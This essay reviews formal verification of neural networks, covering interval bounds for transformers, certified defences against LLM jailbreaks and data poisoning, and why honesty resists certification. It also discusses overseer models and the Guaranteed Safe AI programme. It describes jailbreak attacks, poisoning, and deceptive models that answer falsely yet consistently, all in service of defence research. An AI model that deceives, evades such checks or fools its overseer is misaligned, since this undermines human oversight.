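At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1, but the first plane gives 3 and the second gives exactly −1. An earlier verifier always used the first plane. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses a weighted average of the two and adjusts the weight by gradient descent until the proof succeeds or time runs out. Averaging doesn't help at q = k = 0, where the product is 0 but both planes give 1. With 512 hidden values split among eight heads, each score is the sum of 64 such products, and their errors also add up.

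Liu and colleagues tested sentiment classifiers with one to six layers, as well as TinyBERT, a compact language model with about 14.5 million parameters. They allowed perturbations within an l1 ball around a single word's representation, which limits the total change across its coordinates. On six-layer networks, their method certified radii up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier verifier did, but the other words in the sentence had to stay fixed.

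Ataei studied a larger model, GPT-2 small, but certified each of its 144 attention heads separately. GPT-2 small is a 2019 language model with about 124 million parameters. Every token the head reads, including the query, could move within an l2 ball around its normalized representation. When the radius was 0.1% of each token vector's length, the certificate overestimated the worst case by a median of 0.9% of the range over which the output could move. At 2%, the overestimate was 21%. The certificates were typically four to twenty times tighter than those of CROWN and its optimized version, α-CROWN.

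Bounding one attention head is still far from proving anything about the text GPT-2 produces. The model has 12 blocks, each with 12 heads and a feed-forward network, and a proof for the whole model would have to carry the uncertainty through all of them.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, solved another part of the problem. Given an interval for each attention score, their method finds the tightest possible bound on the softmax output, in time only slightly more than proportional to the number of tokens. They tested it on attention models for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Because it starts from these intervals, the method cannot recover precision already lost in bounding the query-key products.

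### Bounds in deep networks and long texts

The error in interval bounds grows with depth, and it grows exponentially in the randomly initialized linear networks that Mao and colleagues analysed. If their estimate for two layers applied to each successive pair in a linear network of 100 layers and width 4,096, the true range before training would be about 10^−85 of the interval range. This is only an illustration, because transformers have shortcut connections and are not linear. IBP training can offset much of this error, but on CIFAR-10 it already struggled with networks deeper than seven layers.

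Normalization layers loosen the bounds further because they divide by a variance that depends on every coordinate. Ataei proved that methods which bound one operation at a time add up the separate worst cases in the curved part of a function, although a single input usually cannot produce all of them at once. For the variance inside one normalization layer of GPT-2 small, bounding each coordinate separately overstates the second-order term by a factor of 767. Adjusting the slopes of the bounding lines cannot remove this error.

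Lipschitz bounds are subject to the same multiplication. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers while limiting how much each weight matrix could stretch its input, then combined these limits into one bound for the whole network. This bound limits how much the output can change relative to any change in the input representation. A transformer with 145 million parameters and a bound below 10 correctly predicted the next token of internet text 21.2% of the time, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same kind. To match the ordinary model, the constrained transformer needed a bound of 10^264, which is useless as a guarantee.

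On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the network's activations stayed far below that worst case. None exceeded 160, while the largest in the ordinary model was 148,480. For simplicity, Newhouse and colleagues multiplied and added the layers' separate bounds, which ignores that one input rarely drives every layer to its extreme. A tighter way of combining the bounds might therefore prove a much stronger guarantee for the same weights.

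Long texts raise a similar question about time. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, studied IBP in recurrent models, which read one token at a time and keep a memory of fixed size, called the state. In the simplest case, each number h in the state changes by the rule

new h = a × h + u

where a lies between 0 and 1 and u comes from the current token. If a is 0.9 and each token adds an uncertainty of 0.01, the uncertainty in h settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, however long the text is. Xie and Alanwar proved that for models built this way, including the well-known Mamba, intervals lose precision within a step but not from one step to the next.

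Other models rotate their state, and intervals can fail completely for them. One example in the paper multiplies a two-number state by a matrix that rotates it by 45 degrees and shrinks its length by 15% at each step. The true uncertainty never exceeds 4.7 times the uncertainty of a single input. But each rotated box needs a larger upright box around it, so the interval grows by 20% per step, and after 100 steps it is about 200 million times the input uncertainty. Using disks instead of boxes solves the problem when the rotation is fixed.

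Xie and Alanwar then trained models with two layers of width 64 to classify film reviews. The attacker could replace any combination of words, each with one of up to eight near-synonyms. Ordinarily trained models had no certificates against this attack. When the training loss also covered endlessly repeated text before the review, one type of recurrent model reached 83.7% standard accuracy and had certificates for 72.2% of reviews. Those certificates hold however many times an altered passage is repeated before the review.

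This is the closest recent text counterpart to the CIFAR-10 record, and it shows that certified training can work for long inputs. But the guarantee is narrow. The models certified no reviews when the preceding text could be any sequence of just eight different tokens. The version with the figures above had a capped memory length and retained no detectable trace of the review after 4,096 neutral tokens. The training also worked without the cap. With Mamba, two of three training runs using the same recipe ended below 78% standard accuracy.

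### What training and proof would cost

Developers could afford to compute interval bounds even for a frontier model, but these bounds are loose. Methods that mix intervals with attacks can cost about ten times as much as ordinary training. That expense is trivial for CNN-7, but not for a model whose ordinary training already strains its developer's budget.

Proof takes even more compute, because the mixed methods depend on branch and bound. If every level of splitting doubles the number of cases, 20 levels produce about a million cases and 40 levels about a trillion. Mao and colleagues say that the compute required by the best verifiers grows exponentially with network size, and verifying a CIFAR-10 test set already takes days. Splitting also helps less in a transformer, because softmax remains curved however finely a verifier divides its inputs, whereas a ReLU is exactly linear on each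 side of zero.

Measured certification times for transformers grow quickly with depth and context length. Liu and colleagues needed an average of 6 seconds to find the largest certifiable radius for a one-layer network on film-review sentences and 974 seconds for a six-layer one, using two GPUs. For a single head of GPT-2 small, Ataei's median time rose from 22 seconds with 5 tokens in view to 382 seconds with 13. At 382 seconds per head, covering all 144 heads for one position in a text would take about 15 hours, and frontier models process many thousands of tokens.

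Researchers have therefore turned to weaker guarantees for large language models. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) certifies Llama-3, a family that starts at eight billion parameters, against an attacker who may change a limited number of tokens in one part of the prompt. The system runs the model on many copies of the prompt, each with random parts deleted, and combines the answers, much as randomized smoothing does for images. The guarantee therefore applies to the combined answer, not to the underlying model. In tests, the system reduced the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%.

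Such certificates are valid only if their assumptions are true. SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in the prompt, and its guarantee assumes that every attack fails once at least k characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds. As more characters changed, the success rate of real attacks fell exponentially instead of dropping to zero, so the paper replaced the assumption with a probability estimated from known attacks. That estimate could also be wrong for an attack unlike those in the data.

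The table sums up how far each kind of guarantee reached.

| Study | Model | Perturbation set | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newhouse and colleagues | transformer, 145 million parameters | any change to the input representation | how far the output can move |
| Liu and colleagues | transformers of one to six layers; TinyBERT | l1 ball around one word | the predicted sentiment |
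| Ataei | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | l2 ball around every token a head reads | one attention head |
| Xie and Alanwar | recurrent models, two layers of width 64 | synonym swaps, with repeated text before the review | the predicted sentiment |
| Cheng and colleagues | Llama-3, from eight billion parameters | a limited number of changed tokens | the combined answer of many runs |

Hu and colleagues certified image classifiers with up to two billion parameters, but these classifiers had no attention layers, and the certificates covered only l2 changes to the input. Nobody seems to have given a useful deterministic certificate for the behaviour of a complete language model with even a billion parameters.

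### Why a pixel ball is easier to define than honesty

A certificate needs a set of inputs and a condition on the output. For an image, these are the ball B(x, ε) and the condition that the correct class scores highest. A program can check both from the numbers alone.

Certification needs a defined set of inputs and a condition that can be computed from the network's outputs, and "the model does not deceive" has neither. The inputs would be every conversation the model might have. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^4,699 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, and small balls around known examples cover almost none of them. The condition is even harder to define, because whether a sentence deceives depends on what the model represents as true, what the reader already believes and what the sentence is meant to achieve. No known formula computes these from a network's outputs.

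Stability also does not guarantee honesty. A model that gave the same false answer to every rewording of a question would be perfectly stable. In image classification, predictions are checked against human labels, so an image counts as certified only if its prediction is both stable and correct. No such labels exist for questions that people cannot check, and deception would matter most on those questions.

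For a property like honesty, researchers can certify a measurable stand-in, such as the output of a probe (a small classifier trained to detect a concept in a network's internal activations). Ataei's method bounds how far an attention head can push the activations in any chosen direction, including the one a probe measures. The proof would then show that the head cannot raise the probe's output above some level. Experiments would still be needed to establish whether a low output means the model is honest.

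*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) shows how narrow a precise stand-in can be. Its certificates can prove that an attacker who alters a limited amount of training data cannot make the system produce a particular phrase, such as the paper's example of advice to mix bleach with ammonia. The same advice in different words needs its own proof. The method also has an ensemble vote on every token, and the experiments split the training data into 500 parts. The paper calls this approach infeasible for real-time use.

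Rising certified accuracy is therefore weak evidence that honesty can be certified. It measures how well researchers can prove a property that they could write down in one line from the start. Honesty still lacks a definition that can be computed, and better bounds would become useful only once someone had one.

### Formal guarantees and their critics

People have hoped to use worst-case guarantees for AI alignment for as long as IBP training has existed. In *Techniques for Optimizing Worst-Case Performance* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed verification alongside adversarial training and interpretability. He distinguished benign failures, in which a system performs badly in an unfamiliar situation, from malign ones, in which it competently pursues a goal nobody intended. In his view, only malign failures have to be ruled out in the worst case.

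If that is right, certified accuracy is too strict a measure, because it counts every confusion of a cat with a dog as a failure, and a system could misclassify many images without ever doing anything malign. The absence of malign behavior might also be easier to certify, since training could keep the system far from catastrophic actions, and loose bounds can suffice when the margin is large. But malign behavior is harder to define than misclassification, because test sets have no label for it. One option is to have a trusted overseer, perhaps another AI system, judge each action, and to certify that the overseer would not object. Verification would then have to cover two networks at once, and any mistake by the overseer would become part of the guarantee.

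*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, sets out a broader programme with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may limit the probability of harm rather than rule it out.

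This programme does not have to certify a frontier network. A large, untrusted model could design a controller for a power grid, and the verifier could check the controller, which might be a short program or a small network. The large model could also supply the proof, because checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. The CIFAR-10 record is therefore more relevant than it first appears, because a controller or an alarm might well be no larger than CNN-7, and its inputs might be sensor readings for which a small ball is a sensible model of error.

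Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that such proofs concern symbols and protect people only as far as the world model matches reality. Dickson argues that the threats people fear most, such as engineered pathogens, involve biology and human behaviour too complex to model in the necessary detail, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough. Dickson also doubts that AI will make such modelling much easier before the dangers arrive.

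Supporters can answer that a world model may be cautious instead of exact, with limits wide enough to cover everything that might happen. But wide limits make harmful outcomes look possible, which rules out many useful actions. Certified training has the same tradeoff, since loose bounds reduce standard accuracy. Dickson's objection is strongest for open-ended action in the physical world and much weaker for software and chip designs, where engineers built the system to follow written rules and the world model is largely specified already.

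*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (Koomullil, 2026) takes this safer approach. It leaves the language model unverified and checks the deterministic computations around it with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. In general, such a checker could prove that a database query reads only permitted records, even if the model is unverified, but not that the model's summary of those records is fair. Verifying outputs therefore works best for actions with a formal description, which much of what people ask of a general assistant lacks.

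### Could AI-run research break the trend?

Small groups produced the results to date: CC-Dist has one author and AD-CERT has three. AI systems can now write research code, run experiments and prove research-level theorems, so the amount of work on certification could grow much faster than it did between 2018 and 2026. The field suits automation unusually well because certified accuracy is a single number that a program can compute, and a sound verifier's proof is equally valid whether a person or an AI system invented the training method.

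The automated search by Kaulen and colleagues gives some idea of what more labour can do, although a statistical model, not an AI agent, chose the settings. The search lifted MTL-IBP, a 2023 method, above the newer AD-CERT on TinyImageNet, but did not break the plateau on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. More effort seems to help where people had searched too little, while breaking the plateau probably requires a new idea, as SortNet was in 2022. AI agents might find such ideas, but this search is no evidence that they will, because it only tuned existing methods.

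The hardness theorems for ReLU networks and attention heads apply to AI researchers as much as to human ones, but they concern worst cases and don't rule out networks designed to be easy to verify. AI's help with proofs weakens Dickson's doubt about progress in verification, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring the physical world.

The same research labour also speeds up the models that someone would have to certify. CNN-7 has stayed the same size since 2021, while language models have grown from GPT-2's 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to a trillion. Even the largest certified image classifier, with two billion, is about 500 times smaller. If the largest certifiable network grows by a factor g each year and the largest model by a factor f, the gap closes after

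log(500) / log(g/f) years

With g = 3 and f = 2, the gap closes in about 15 years. If g equals f, it never closes, however fast both grow. Size is a crude measure, and even if the gap closed, the property to be certified would still be undefined. Each certificate also applies to only one set of weights, so developers would need a new proof after every model update.
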